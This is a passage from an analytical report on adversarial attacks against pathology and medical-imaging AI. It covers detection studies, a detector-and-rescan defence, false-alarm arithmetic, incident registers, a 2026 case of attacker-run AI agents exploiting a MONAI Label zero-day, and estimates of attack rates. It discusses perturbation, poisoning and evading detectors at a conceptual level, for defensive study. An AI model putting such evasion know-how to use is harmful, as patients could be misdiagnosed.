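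Five specialists in breast imaging then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and more experienced readers did no better. The best reader also accepted 94% of the real images. Another recognised 51% of the altered images but accepted only 65% of the real ones. After studying 100 real images beside their altered versions, this reader recognised 65% of the altered images but accepted only 49% of the real ones, so the training had mainly made the reader more suspicious. A third reader went from recognising 35% of the altered images to 51% after the training, and still accepted nearly all the real ones.

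These percentages don't show how often a radiologist would notice tampering in routine practice. The readers knew they were looking for fakes, which made the task easier, but they saw the images at reduced resolution and without the patients' earlier mammograms or notes, which made it harder. They also gave no diagnoses, so we can't tell how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. The senior author, Shandong Wu, said the aim was to show that "this type of attack is possible" (quoted in Jercich, *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*).

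Later work suggests that radiologists are much better at spotting fake images when warned. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a test in which 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, seven mentioned AI-generated images, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Once the radiologists knew that fakes were present, they told real from fake 75% of the time. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans where researchers had added it, and called patients healthy in 94% of the scans where they had removed it.

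Forged tissue on a slide seems at least as hard to recognise. In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals*, four pathologists did no better than chance at telling real from synthetic in 80 small images of kidney tumours, half of them synthetic. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) tested 526 people with some training in histology, mostly undergraduates, on images of mouse kidney. The participants were right 69% of the time, although they knew to expect fakes. Both tests used small, isolated images. On a whole slide, a forged tumour would also have to fit the tissue around it and the other slides from the same biopsy.

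### The detector and the second scan

Pathology has one advantage over radiology because laboratories keep the glass slide. A technician who doubts a slide image can scan the same tissue again, whereas a mammogram exists only as a digital image and can be checked against the patient only by taking another.

Wang and colleagues base their proposed defence on this. A small neural network, the detector, checks each image for signs of a perturbation. If it raises an alarm, the laboratory rescans the patient's slide and checks the new image. If the alarm repeats, staff scan a reference slide known to be clean. The table shows what the team infers from each outcome and an innocent explanation that would also account for it.

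| New scan of the patient's slide | Scan of the reference slide | Inferred source | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Not needed | Someone altered the file after the scan | The first alarm was a chance error |
| Alarm | Alarm | Someone has tampered with the scanner | The detector reacts to a harmless change in the scanner |
| Alarm | No alarm | The patient's slide or coverslip carries the pattern | The detector reacts to something unusual in this tissue |

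The hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed would help with the first row. If the stored file still matches the code the scanner computed, nobody has altered it since, and the alarm was probably a mistake. A hash can't help with the other two rows, because in both the pattern is already in the image when the scanner computes the code.

Rescanning also exposes a swapped or forged image file, since the new scan will show different tissue. But if someone swapped the glass slide or picked a convenient section, both scans will show the same tissue, so rescanning won't reveal it.

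The last part of the proposal is to have a pathologist read the case independently. This protects the patient from a false diagnosis whatever caused it, though it doesn't reveal the source. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the pathologist should record an opinion before seeing the software's answer, because seeing the AI score first makes the check less independent.

### How many alarms would be real

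The smaller of the two detectors the team tested caught 99.66% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. If attacks are rare, almost every alarm will therefore be false.

Suppose that someone alters one image in 100,000. The detector will almost certainly catch it. It will also raise a false alarm on 1.31% of the other 99,999 images, which is about 1,310 of them. The chance that any given alarm is real is

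(0.00001 × 0.9966) / (0.00001 × 0.9966 + 0.99999 × 0.0131) ≈ 0.00076,

or about one in 1,300. The larger detector clears 99.52% of clean images, which improves the odds to about one in 480. If attackers altered one image in 1,000 instead, about one alarm in 14 from the smaller detector would be real.

If these rates applied to whole slides, a laboratory that scanned 500 slides a day would have six or seven false alarms a day and one real attack about every 200 working days. Rescanning six or seven slides takes little work. The greater danger is that staff who have investigated a thousand false alarms will stop taking alarms seriously before a real attack occurs.

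A laboratory could reduce the false alarms by combining results across a slide. The detector's figures probably refer to small patches, since most of the paper's other experiments used them. If so, a clean slide of 1,000 patches would set off about 13 alarms, and a slide with the universal perturbation on every patch would set off nearly 1,000. A rule that ignored any slide with fewer than 500 alarms would almost always classify both kinds of slide correctly, unless an odd stain or a new scanner caused errors across a whole slide. But the same rule would miss the attack that Liu and colleagues tested, which altered only about one patch in a thousand. Even if the detector flagged that patch, one more alarm would not stand out from the 13 or so false ones.

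The detector might miss the patch entirely. The team trained and tested it on the same kind of fixed pattern, so the 99.66% result is weak evidence of how well it would detect other perturbations. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also design a pattern to evade it, much as Wang and colleagues got past their own blurring defence when they designed the attack to account for it.

### When no pathologist can check the result

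The chance that someone notices a false result also depends on how the laboratory uses the software. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 study of software for reading prostate slides, lists several possible uses: screening slides before the pathologist reads them, giving a second opinion afterwards, or sorting a long queue so that suspicious cases come first.

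If a pathologist reads every slide, they can still see a tumour that an attack has hidden from the software. If the software only sorts the queue, the attack may just delay the reading of that slide. An attack on a second-opinion tool is harder to notice because it suppresses an alert. It harms the patient only if the pathologist has also missed the cancer, but in that case nobody has a reason to look again.

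The risk is much greater if a laboratory lets the software clear slides that no pathologist then reads. Products sold as adjuncts aren't meant for this, but it is an obvious way to save time. A false negative would go straight into the report. Audits would catch some attacks. If pathologists re-read a random 5% of the cleared slides, they would have a 5% chance of seeing any given altered slide and a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20.

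A second reading doesn't help when the software measures something people can't see. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that models can infer gene mutations and microsatellite instability from an ordinary stained slide, which would normally take a separate molecular test. That test can catch the software's errors, but only if the patient gets it, and MSIntuit is designed to spare some patients the test. If an attack stops the software from ruling out the DNA-repair fault, the test reveals the error, but if an attack makes it rule out a fault that the patient has, the test isn't done and the error stays hidden.

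The laboratory could check a TROP2 score by rescanning the slide and rerunning the software, which would expose an altered file, but someone would first have to doubt the score. Even the patient's later health would not show whether a ten-year risk estimate came from an altered image. Some patients in a low-risk group relapse even when the software works perfectly, so an oncologist who sees one relapse has little reason to suspect the image.

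## What incident records and practitioner surveys show

If a laboratory noticed an attack on its pathology AI product, the case might appear in one of several public registers. No confirmed case has come to light so far, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because nobody appears to have published a systematic check of these registers for pathology products.

Such a case would also be hard to label in most of the registers. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the kind of record each register keeps.

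| Register | What it collects | How an altered slide image would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports of harm or near harm from AI, which anyone can submit | As an attack, if a journalist or a court had already called it one |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Selected attacks on AI systems, both real incidents and researchers' exercises | As an adversarial example, with the exact technique |
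| FDA device reports (MAUDE) | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices | As a wrong result or a software fault |
| FDA recalls | Products that a company corrects or withdraws | As a software correction, if the company changed the product |
| CISA medical advisories | Security flaws in named medical products | As the flaw that let the attacker in, without the altered image |
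| US health-breach register | Breaches of health data that affect 500 or more people | As a hacking incident, if it involved enough patients |

### Who would have to file the report

Suppose a perturbation hides a tumour from Paige Prostate, but the pathologist sees the tumour on the slide, so the patient comes to no harm. The FDA may never hear of the case, because US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions, but only if they learn about them. If the pathologist misses the tumour too, the cancer may surface years later, and any report would most likely describe a false negative. The FDA's database has codes for wrong results and for computer-security problems, but none for an image altered to fool a model.

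The database is unlikely to hold much about pathology AI, because the FDA has authorised few products that read whole-slide images. Software that a hospital builds for its own use has no outside manufacturer to file reports about it. Recall notices have the same gap. A company that changed its software after an attack could also call the change a security update without mentioning the attack.

Specialist AI registers have better terms for describing incidents but depend on publicity. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports, so a single altered slide would probably appear in it only after a prosecution, a lawsuit or a leak. This may partly explain why Apruzzese and his co-authors found no adversarial examples there.

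MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI. ATLAS has the most precise terms, distinguishing white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer, and it marks whether a case was a real incident or an exercise. But MITRE picks cases because they are instructive, so we can't use the number of cases to estimate how often attacks happen.

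Researchers who have tried to collect AI security incidents from all industries have found few. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones for a total of 32. Many of these incidents resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. This may be because attackers use simple methods when those work, or because people recognise a stolen password more easily than a manipulated model.

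A shared format for reports might help. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) consulted people from companies, non-profits, research and government for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and concluded that the reporting of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards. They proposed a taxonomy that would record who was affected and which security measures apply. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, argued that existing methods of incident response cover data leaks reasonably well but largely leave out manipulated inputs and tampering with models. According to the agenda, organisations have no clear way to detect such incidents, work out who caused them or repair the damage. A laboratory that suspected an attack on its AI would therefore have little guidance about what evidence to keep.

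Security registers record how intruders get in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes advisories about flaws in medical products, including image archives and viewers, often before anyone has exploited them. It also keeps a shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Both lists are best suited to faults that a vendor can repair in a particular version of a product. They are less suited to sensitivity to perturbations, because nearly every image model has it to some degree and no single patch removes it.

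The US Department of Health and Human Services' breach register would omit most of the attacks described so far. It publicly lists only breaches that affect at least 500 people, and an employee who alters one slide affects one patient. A saboteur who put a universal perturbation on a whole archive could pass the threshold, but the entry would probably be labelled "hacking", as it would for a ransomware attack. European data-protection law counts the unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, but laboratories report these breaches to a regulator, which doesn't normally publish individual cases.

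### AI agents on a medical-imaging server

In the closest recent case, in September 2026, an attacker took over a server at a university in East Asia, outside mainland China. The server ran MONAI Label, an open-source program that research teams use to label medical images and train models on them. The program can work with pathology slides as well as radiology scans, but the published accounts don't specify what kind of images this server held.

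We know an unusual amount about what the attacker wanted because, on 10 September, Amazon's threat-intelligence team found a control panel the attacker had left open on the internet. The panel belonged to Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, the trial break-ins that organisations commission to check their own defences. Amazon could read the attacker's prompts, the task settings and the history of what the agents had done. The attacker had given the agents a list of addresses and a goal, which Amazon quotes as "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a server. The agents planned and adjusted their own steps for about 48 hours, starting on 8 September.

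Most of the agents' attempts failed. In one, they took 148 actions over 16 hours without success, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. The target was a university database, and KBY Technologies' *Amazon* (2026) reports that it did not require a password. In another attempt, which lasted more than six hours, the agents compiled about 80 real usernames for a university server and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, none of which worked.

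The third target ran MONAI Label, in which the agents found a flaw that appeared in no public database. They made their first unauthorised change to the server's files about 11 minutes after they first surveyed the application. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents gained full control later, in a separate session. The operator then gave them a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon believes the attacker had broken into that network through the same flaw but hasn't confirmed this.

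Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence. Its evidence is that the prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the clock was set to China Standard Time and the targets were likely to interest China. Amazon did not identify a known group or establish that a government was involved.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November. US federal agencies had until 26 November to deal with it (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The program's maintainers had corrected the source code on 19 October, but by 21 November they had still not released a corrected version. Laboratories that used the program had to rely on measures such as turning on its login and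 blocking untrusted network traffic.

None of these accounts reports that the attacker altered an image, a label or a model. The attacker had full control of the server, though, and could probably have altered all three. Changing the labels would have been a form of poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data so that the model learns mistakes. A model trained on that server could then have introduced errors into later research or a product without anyone tampering with a patient's slide.

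The lack of reported tampering is only moderate evidence that none took place. Amazon's account is based mainly on the attacker's control panel, which is a good record of what the agents did through Cairn but would not show what the operator did by other means once they had access. The universities were not Amazon's customers, so Amazon had to notify them through a government partner, and neither university has published its own account. KBY Technologies had also seen no independent analysis when it covered the case.

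The prompts suggest that the attacker wasn't particularly interested in medical AI. The agents had the same goal at every address, and they got in through an imaging program because it was the one they could break into. Greig reports that Google also saw Cairn in break-ins at US aerospace companies, and that the security firm Gambit described a criminal group using it against online retailers. So the case is a general cyberattack, even though the software that failed was a tool for building medical AI.

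The break-in still matters for pathology because outsiders who want to perturb an image first need a way to change files, and AI agents gained that ability on an imaging server with little human effort. Breaking in is part of the work of a perturbation attack, and that part seems to be getting easier. But the server belonged to a research group. A clinical laboratory's archive may be better protected or just as exposed, and we can't tell which from one success among several failures.

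The case also shows that incidents are hard to count by category. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026), an entry in a small register of AI incidents, puts the case under the main heading "People used AI as a tool", which is accurate because the agents were the attacker's tool. It also tags the case for the security of AI systems. A count by main heading would not include it as an attack on medical AI, but a count based on a search for "medical imaging" and "attack" might. Neither count would show whether the attacker aimed to cause a false diagnosis.

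### Ransomware, open archives and altered scans

The sceptics' best example is a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for hospitals in south-east London. The group Qilin attacked on 3 June 2024, encrypting the company's systems and stealing data that it later published. Blood testing suffered most, and hospitals had to ration the tests that were still available. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures, according to NHS England. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood-test result, caused by the attack, was one factor in a patient's death.

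There is no public report that Qilin changed any test result. The group had deep access to a diagnostics company and used it to lock systems and steal data. It told the BBC that its motive was political, which met with scepticism, but even then it didn't claim to have falsified anything. Patients came to harm because results arrived late or not at all.

The Synnovis case is good evidence about what one criminal group wanted, but much weaker evidence about how common secret tampering is compared with ransomware. A ransomware group has to announce itself to get paid, so hospitals learn of nearly every serious ransomware attack against them. Someone who wants a false result to stand has to keep the attack secret. Even if both kinds of attack were equally common, the public record would still consist almost entirely of ransomware.

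Studies of exposed image servers measure the opportunity for attack. In 2019 Greenbone, a German security company, examined about 2,300 medical image archives connected to the internet and found that outsiders could reach patient data on 590 of them, which held records of about 24 million patients. In 2023 the security firm Aplite found about 3,800 exposed servers in more than 110 countries, with data on about 16 million patients, and warned that attackers could alter some of the records as well as read them. The two totals don't show a trend, because the companies used different methods and counted different things.

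These figures are alarming for privacy, but they are only partial evidence about attacks on pathology AI. The archives mostly held radiology images, since hospitals digitised radiology long before pathology. An intruder with read-only access could use an archive's images to compute a better universal perturbation, but could not alter the stored images. The surveys also don't show that anyone used the access maliciously. A server that doesn't require a login may not keep good records of who visited it, so its owner might be unable to tell whether anyone did.

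The clearest demonstration of altered diagnostic content is CT-GAN, a 2019 study by Mirsky and colleagues in which forged CT scans deceived both radiologists and a lung-cancer screening model. In a separate test, done with a hospital's permission, the team showed that an intruder could gain the access needed to intercept scans on their way from the scanner.

This study goes further than most laboratory work on perturbations because the team examined the hospital's network as well as the images. It shows that each of the two parts of such an attack was feasible in 2019, but not that anyone outside a research team has a motive to combine them. Unlike the faint noise in the pathology experiments, the method changes what a human reader sees.

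| Case | Access | Motive | Did diagnostic content change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONAI Label, 2026 | Full control of a university research server | Access to the server; any further purpose is unknown | None reported |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Enough of the company's systems to encrypt and copy data | Ransom, with a disputed political claim | None reported; results became unavailable |
| Exposed image servers, 2019 and 2023 | Reading images over the internet, and possibly changing some | Security research | No |
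| Altered CT scans, 2019 | A position from which to intercept scans, at a hospital that had agreed | Security research | Yes, in scans for a study |

There is no known case in which a real attacker had the access and a motive to falsify results, and also changed a medical image. Nobody reported a false result in the two cases with real attackers, and researchers carried out the attack in the one case that had false results. But the four cases are not a representative sample, because the attacks that become known are mostly those that someone wanted to publicise.

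### What practitioners say they have seen

Surveys can uncover incidents that never made the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 people who worked with AI, and presented their results as the first published estimate of such AI security incidents. They asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the respondent's AI systems, and asked for a short description.

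Twenty-four people (17.3%) reported an incident, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on the model itself. The researchers classified six of the other incidents as data breaches and four as ordinary security problems, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining nine descriptions were blank or too vague to classify.

Three of those five described evasion, which means getting past a trained model with an altered or chosen input. One said that users sent spam to optimise their strategy for finding a job. The other two described self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had done this on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt that automation threatened their work, and they delayed or sabotaged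 the labels.

The survey found one fairly clear case of evasion among 139 people, and it was closer to gaming a system than to computing a perturbation. None of the five descriptions mentions medicine. The labelling case may be the most relevant to pathology, which also relies on people to label training images. The saboteurs needed no technical skill, already had write access, and had a motive their employer didn't share.

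The respondents' comments also show why a real attack might never be reported as one. Some who considered evasion relevant to their work didn't regard it as a security problem, and one suggested that "it may be a case of overfitting", in which a model fits its training data too closely. Another described something that looked like poisoning but traced it to a badly configured filter. A pathology laboratory would face the same uncertainty if its software suddenly failed on a few slides.

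Of the practitioners who thought evasion irrelevant, eleven said that an attacker couldn't get at the data the model reads, ten said that the threat didn't apply to their use, and seven doubted that anyone would be motivated to try. About half of the full sample rated the chance of an attack in the following 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. These are respondents' opinions about their own systems, and those who have never looked for an attack may give a low estimate for that reason alone.

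The sample limits what we can conclude about hospitals. Eighteen of the 139 respondents worked in healthcare, and the paper doesn't say how many of them, if any, worked on pathology. The team recruited through personal contacts, online communities and direct messages, so the sample wasn't random. Nine people declined because they felt they knew too little or that the subject wasn't relevant to them, and one declined for confidentiality reasons. Many respondents had little for an attacker to target, because 24 worked for organisations only starting to develop models and 32 for organisations still moving models into use. The survey also counts anyone who remembers an incident, whenever it happened, so it can't give an annual rate.

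### How far research matched the access attackers have

In a second survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 271 practitioners, about 42 of them in healthcare, between April and July 2023. They asked whether each part of a system was accessible to third parties, under access control or inaccessible to outsiders. They then compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume.

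Only 4.1% of the practitioners said that a third party could both see the model's parameters and submit an altered input, as white-box evasion requires. For 34.6%, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, which made black-box evasion possible. A quarter of the sample gave third parties no access to the data, the model or the outputs, and another quarter did not answer at least one of the relevant questions.

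Query limits also affect which attacks are possible. About 36% of the sample allowed outsiders no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many of the published black-box attacks needed. Only two of the papers in the comparison described attacks that worked with fewer than 100. In a further 7.4% of the sample, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to build the attack on another model and rely on it to transfer.

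Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice, though every attack they studied was possible against at least one target. They suggest that this lack of access may help to explain why their first survey found so few incidents. The explanation is plausible, and it supports the sceptics on attacks by outsiders.

The survey is much less informative about insiders, because it defined "third party" access as access open to anyone and treated employees and clients as a separate group. Clients include hospitals that buy an AI product and laboratories that scan slides for a drug trial and upload them to a vendor's platform. The people with the strongest financial motives in pathology would therefore mostly fall under "access control", and the figures of 4.1% and 34.6% exclude them. A laboratory that owns the software can usually run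 it as often as it likes, so it can make more queries than most of the outsiders in this survey could.

The 4.1% may also be too low for products built on public foundation models. Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) said they took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. A company that started from a public model could truthfully answer that outsiders can't see its own model, even though anyone can download the original. Liu and colleagues' experiments on whole slides show how much damage an attacker can do with access to only the original model.

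Most of the systems in the survey were also unlike slide readers. More than half of the practitioners worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers, such as rows in a table, whereas one colour patch from a slide has nearly 200,000. The survey covers AI in industry around 2023, and is probably weak evidence that attacks in pathology laboratories are either likely or unlikely.

The researchers also asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack. They couldn't use the answers, which clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100 and seemed to carry little information. Without the detection probability, we can't tell whether a low number of reported attacks means that attacks are rare or that people miss them. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models, detect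 attacks or respond to them. Security teams may have improved since then, but the result suggests that people missed some attacks in the years when these practitioners gained their experience.

### Questions that nobody seems to have asked

We found no newer survey that asks practitioners how often they encounter attacks on medical-imaging AI. We also found no formal expert elicitation on medical imaging or pathology, in which researchers ask a panel of specialists for probabilities and combine the answers by a fixed method. We found only scattered individual opinions, such as Finlayson's doubt in 2019 that attacks on imaging systems were realistic yet. Asking several experts separately would at least show how much they disagree, though their estimates would rest on the same limited evidence.

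The existing surveys also questioned people who build AI. These developers might know that a model had failed, but they rarely see what happens to a slide before it reaches the model. Laboratory managers, trial auditors and insurers' fraud investigators are better placed to notice a swapped image or an odd series of repeat scans. Manufacturers hold complaint files that might contain unexplained errors, but they have little incentive to publish them.

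Researchers could survey laboratories without asking directly about crime. They could ask how often staff rescan a slide or cut another section after an AI score somebody didn't like, and whether the system keeps the first score. Only laboratories that keep both scores could check their records for the suspicious pattern described earlier, in which repeats cluster just below a payment threshold.

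## Can a probability be estimated?

Nobody can calculate the attack rate λ by dividing attacks by laboratory-years, because there are no confirmed attacks to count. The FDA goes further and says that past incidents can't give the likelihood of a cyberattack on a medical device at all. Rough limits on λ are still possible, and although they are very wide, calculating them shows which missing facts matter most.

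### Judging a weakness by how easily someone could use it

Engineers often predict failures from past failures. If a type of scanner lamp has burnt out about once in 10,000 hours, it will probably keep failing at that rate, because the cause is ordinary wear. But a person who wants a false cancer diagnosis chooses when to act, and may do nothing for years until an insurer starts to pay based on the software's output. A long period without fraud is therefore weaker evidence of low future risk than a long period without lamp failures.

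The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, applies this reasoning to all devices with software, including AI. It is the agency's current advice on the security information companies should submit with a new device. The FDA says security failures are difficult to predict because they can be intentional or unintentional, so "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from historical data or modelling. It tells manufacturers to assess exploitability instead. Because ordinary safety analysis uses probabilities, the agency wants companies to assess security separately.

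A company can assume the worst case, or it can justify a milder rating that will hold for the product's whole life. The FDA also recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter the data passing through it, which for a slide reader includes images on their way from the scanner to the software. Under that assumption, the maker could not dismiss a universal perturbation just because nobody is known to have used one. The agency expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a product ages, so a flaw that only a hired tester can exploit today still counts.

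Being "difficult to predict" doesn't necessarily make attacks "not possible to quantify." Burglary and arson are deliberate too, and insurers use past claims to set premiums for both. This works because insurers have many claims and next year's burglaries will mostly resemble this year's. Pathology AI has no claims history and is changing quickly, so the FDA's conclusion is more convincing for pathology AI than its general argument is. The FDA also hasn't always avoided the word "likelihood." In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, it told companies to evaluate the "likelihood of exploit" along with the effect on safety.

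Exploitability is a useful measure for a manufacturer's decisions, because the company can fix a weakness once for all its customers and can't know which of its customers' employees are dishonest. But a laboratory can't work out from exploitability alone how many attacks to expect. Suppose two laboratories run the same product on the same kind of server. One reads biopsies for its own pathologists, and the other is paid for each patient it enrols in a drug trial. The software is equally exploitable in both, but someone at the second has much more reason to attack it.

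### What European rules ask

European device law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a manufacturer can't leave probability out altogether. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the EU's member states, explains how to apply this definition to security in its *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019). The group accepts that nobody knows whether someone will exploit a weakness until it happens. It therefore advises manufacturers to assume that someone might eventually find and use any exploitable weakness, and to treat this as foreseeable misuse. In practice this is close to the American approach.

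The group also suggests supporting an estimate of likelihood with a scoring system such as CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. CVSS rates a flaw by factors like whether the attacker needs a login and how much damage they could do. It measures severity and doesn't forecast attacks. The MONAI Label flaw scored close to the maximum, but a hospital can't predict from that score how many such servers attackers will break into.

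Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't specify how large a perturbation a model must withstand or what rate of attacks is acceptable, so a manufacturer still has to judge how serious the threat is.

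The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than a dishonest laboratory, which is authorised to scan its own slides and run the software. The sentence about adversarial examples doesn't specify who supplies the input, so it may cover insiders too. The article also treats accidental errors and faults separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of a changed output from natural ones, such as data that differ from the training set.

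Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. Amendments now in force delay many of the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the new date for medical devices and diagnostic tests is 2 August 2028. The European Commission has proposed making the device regulations the main rules for these products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament was due to vote on that reform in December.

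### Five factors, and the evidence for each

A laboratory that has to decide how much to spend on protection needs some idea of how often attacks will happen. The earlier formula for harmful attacks, H = λ × s × h, treats the attack rate as a single number. Splitting λ into three parts shows where the ignorance lies:

H = m × a × g × s × h.

Here m is the number of times a year, per laboratory, that someone sets out to get a false result. The chance that this person has or gains write access is a, and g is the chance that they then choose to manipulate the image rather than, say, edit the report. As before, s is the chance that the manipulation changes the software's output as intended, and h is the chance that a patient then comes to harm. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

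The ranges in this table are invented only to show how the uncertainties combine. They apply to an insider at a laboratory that scans its own slides.

| Factor | Evidence | Invented range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, attempts to get a false result | No counts for pathology slides; fraud cases show only that motives exist | 0.0001 to 0.1 a year | 1,000 |
| a, write access | Strong for insiders whose job provides it; patchy for outsiders | 0.5 to 1 | 2 |
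| g, choosing to manipulate the image | A few known intrusions, with no reported image changes | 0.01 to 0.5 | 50 |
| s, changing the output | Many experiments, nearly all on research models | 0.3 to 1 | 3.3 |
| h, escaping review and doing harm | Experiments on how often readers follow wrong advice | 0.05 to 0.5 | 10 |

Multiplying the lowest values gives one harmful attack in about 130 million laboratory-years, and multiplying the highest gives one in 40. The highest result is more than three million times the lowest. This range overstates the uncertainty, because all five factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but it still shows which factors contribute most to it. If researchers knew s exactly, the results would still differ by a factor of a million, whereas knowing m exactly would reduce that to about 3,300. Most of the published research is about s, even though a is the only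 factor that would narrow the estimate less.

The factors also depend on one another. Someone careful enough to compute a perturbation is probably also careful enough to choose a borderline case that a pathologist won't question. So h should come from attackers of that kind, because an average over everyone who has wanted a false result would be too low.

### The rule of three

Another approach is to ignore motives and start from the empty record. Suppose attacks happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per laboratory-year. The chance of seeing none in n laboratory-years is then

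e^(−λn).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, that happens when λn = 3, so the bound is

λ = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of having no recorded attacks would be less than one in 20.

This assumes that laboratories record every attack. If they recognise and record only a fraction d of them, the expected number of recorded attacks falls from λn to λdn, and the bound rises to 3/(nd).

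In a hypothetical example, 50 laboratories have each used a product for four years, a total of 200 laboratory-years, with no known attack. If they would have recognised every attack, the bound is 3/200, or 0.015 attacks a year at each laboratory, which is about one every 67 years. If they would have recognised one in ten, the bound is 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. If they would have recognised one in a hundred, it is 1.5 a year. At that rate, 300 attacks could have taken place across the 50 laboratories, and they would be expected to recognise only three.

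Nobody knows n or d for pathology AI. Laboratories can easily mistake an attack for a software error, so d is probably low. It is probably lowest for the attacks that matter most, those that the pathologist misses.

### What prior belief adds

A rule-of-three bound of 0.15 means that the empty record would be surprising if the rate were higher than 0.15. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 0.15, or even that there's a 95% chance that it is lower. To get a probability for the rate itself, we have to start with a belief about the rate and update that belief using the record.

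Statisticians often describe such a belief with a gamma distribution, whose mean is its shape divided by its rate. For example, a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 10 laboratory-years give a mean of 0.05 attacks per laboratory-year, or one attack in 20 laboratory-years. A shape below 1 puts most of the probability on very low values but leaves some for much higher ones. This prior carries about as much weight as half an attack in 10 laboratory-years of perfect observation.

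Updating is simple. We add the number of recorded attacks to the shape, and the effective period of observation, nd, to the rate. With no attacks in 200 laboratory-years, the new mean is

0.5 / (10 + 200d).

| Detection probability d | Effective observation (laboratory-years) | Rule-of-three bound | New mean | Rate with a 95% chance of being higher than the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the record | 0 | None | 0.05 | 0.19 |
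| 1 | 200 | 0.015 | 0.0024 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.064 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.042 | 0.16 |

If laboratories detect every attack, 200 years without a reported attack lowers the mean to about a twentieth of its starting value. If they recognise only one attack in a hundred, the same record lowers it by only a sixth, so the result mostly reflects what we believed at the start.

This helps to explain why the two sides can still disagree after seeing the same record of no attacks. Suppose that someone who expects attacks starts with a mean of 0.5 a year and a sceptic starts with 0.0005, a thousandfold difference. (The shape is 0.5 for both, and the rates are 1 and 1,000.) If d is 1, their estimates fall to 0.0025 and 0.0004, about six times apart. If d is 0.01, they end at 0.17 and 0.0005, more than 300 times apart. Finding out how many attacks laboratories would notice could therefore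 reduce the disagreement more than several more years without a recorded attack.

The empty record is also weak evidence that d is low. If we use the first prior and treat the three values of d in the table as equally likely, the empty record raises the probability of the lowest value from 33% to 53%, because laboratories that miss attacks will usually have nothing to report. The mean attack rate then falls from 0.05 to 0.028.

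### Where the assumptions fail

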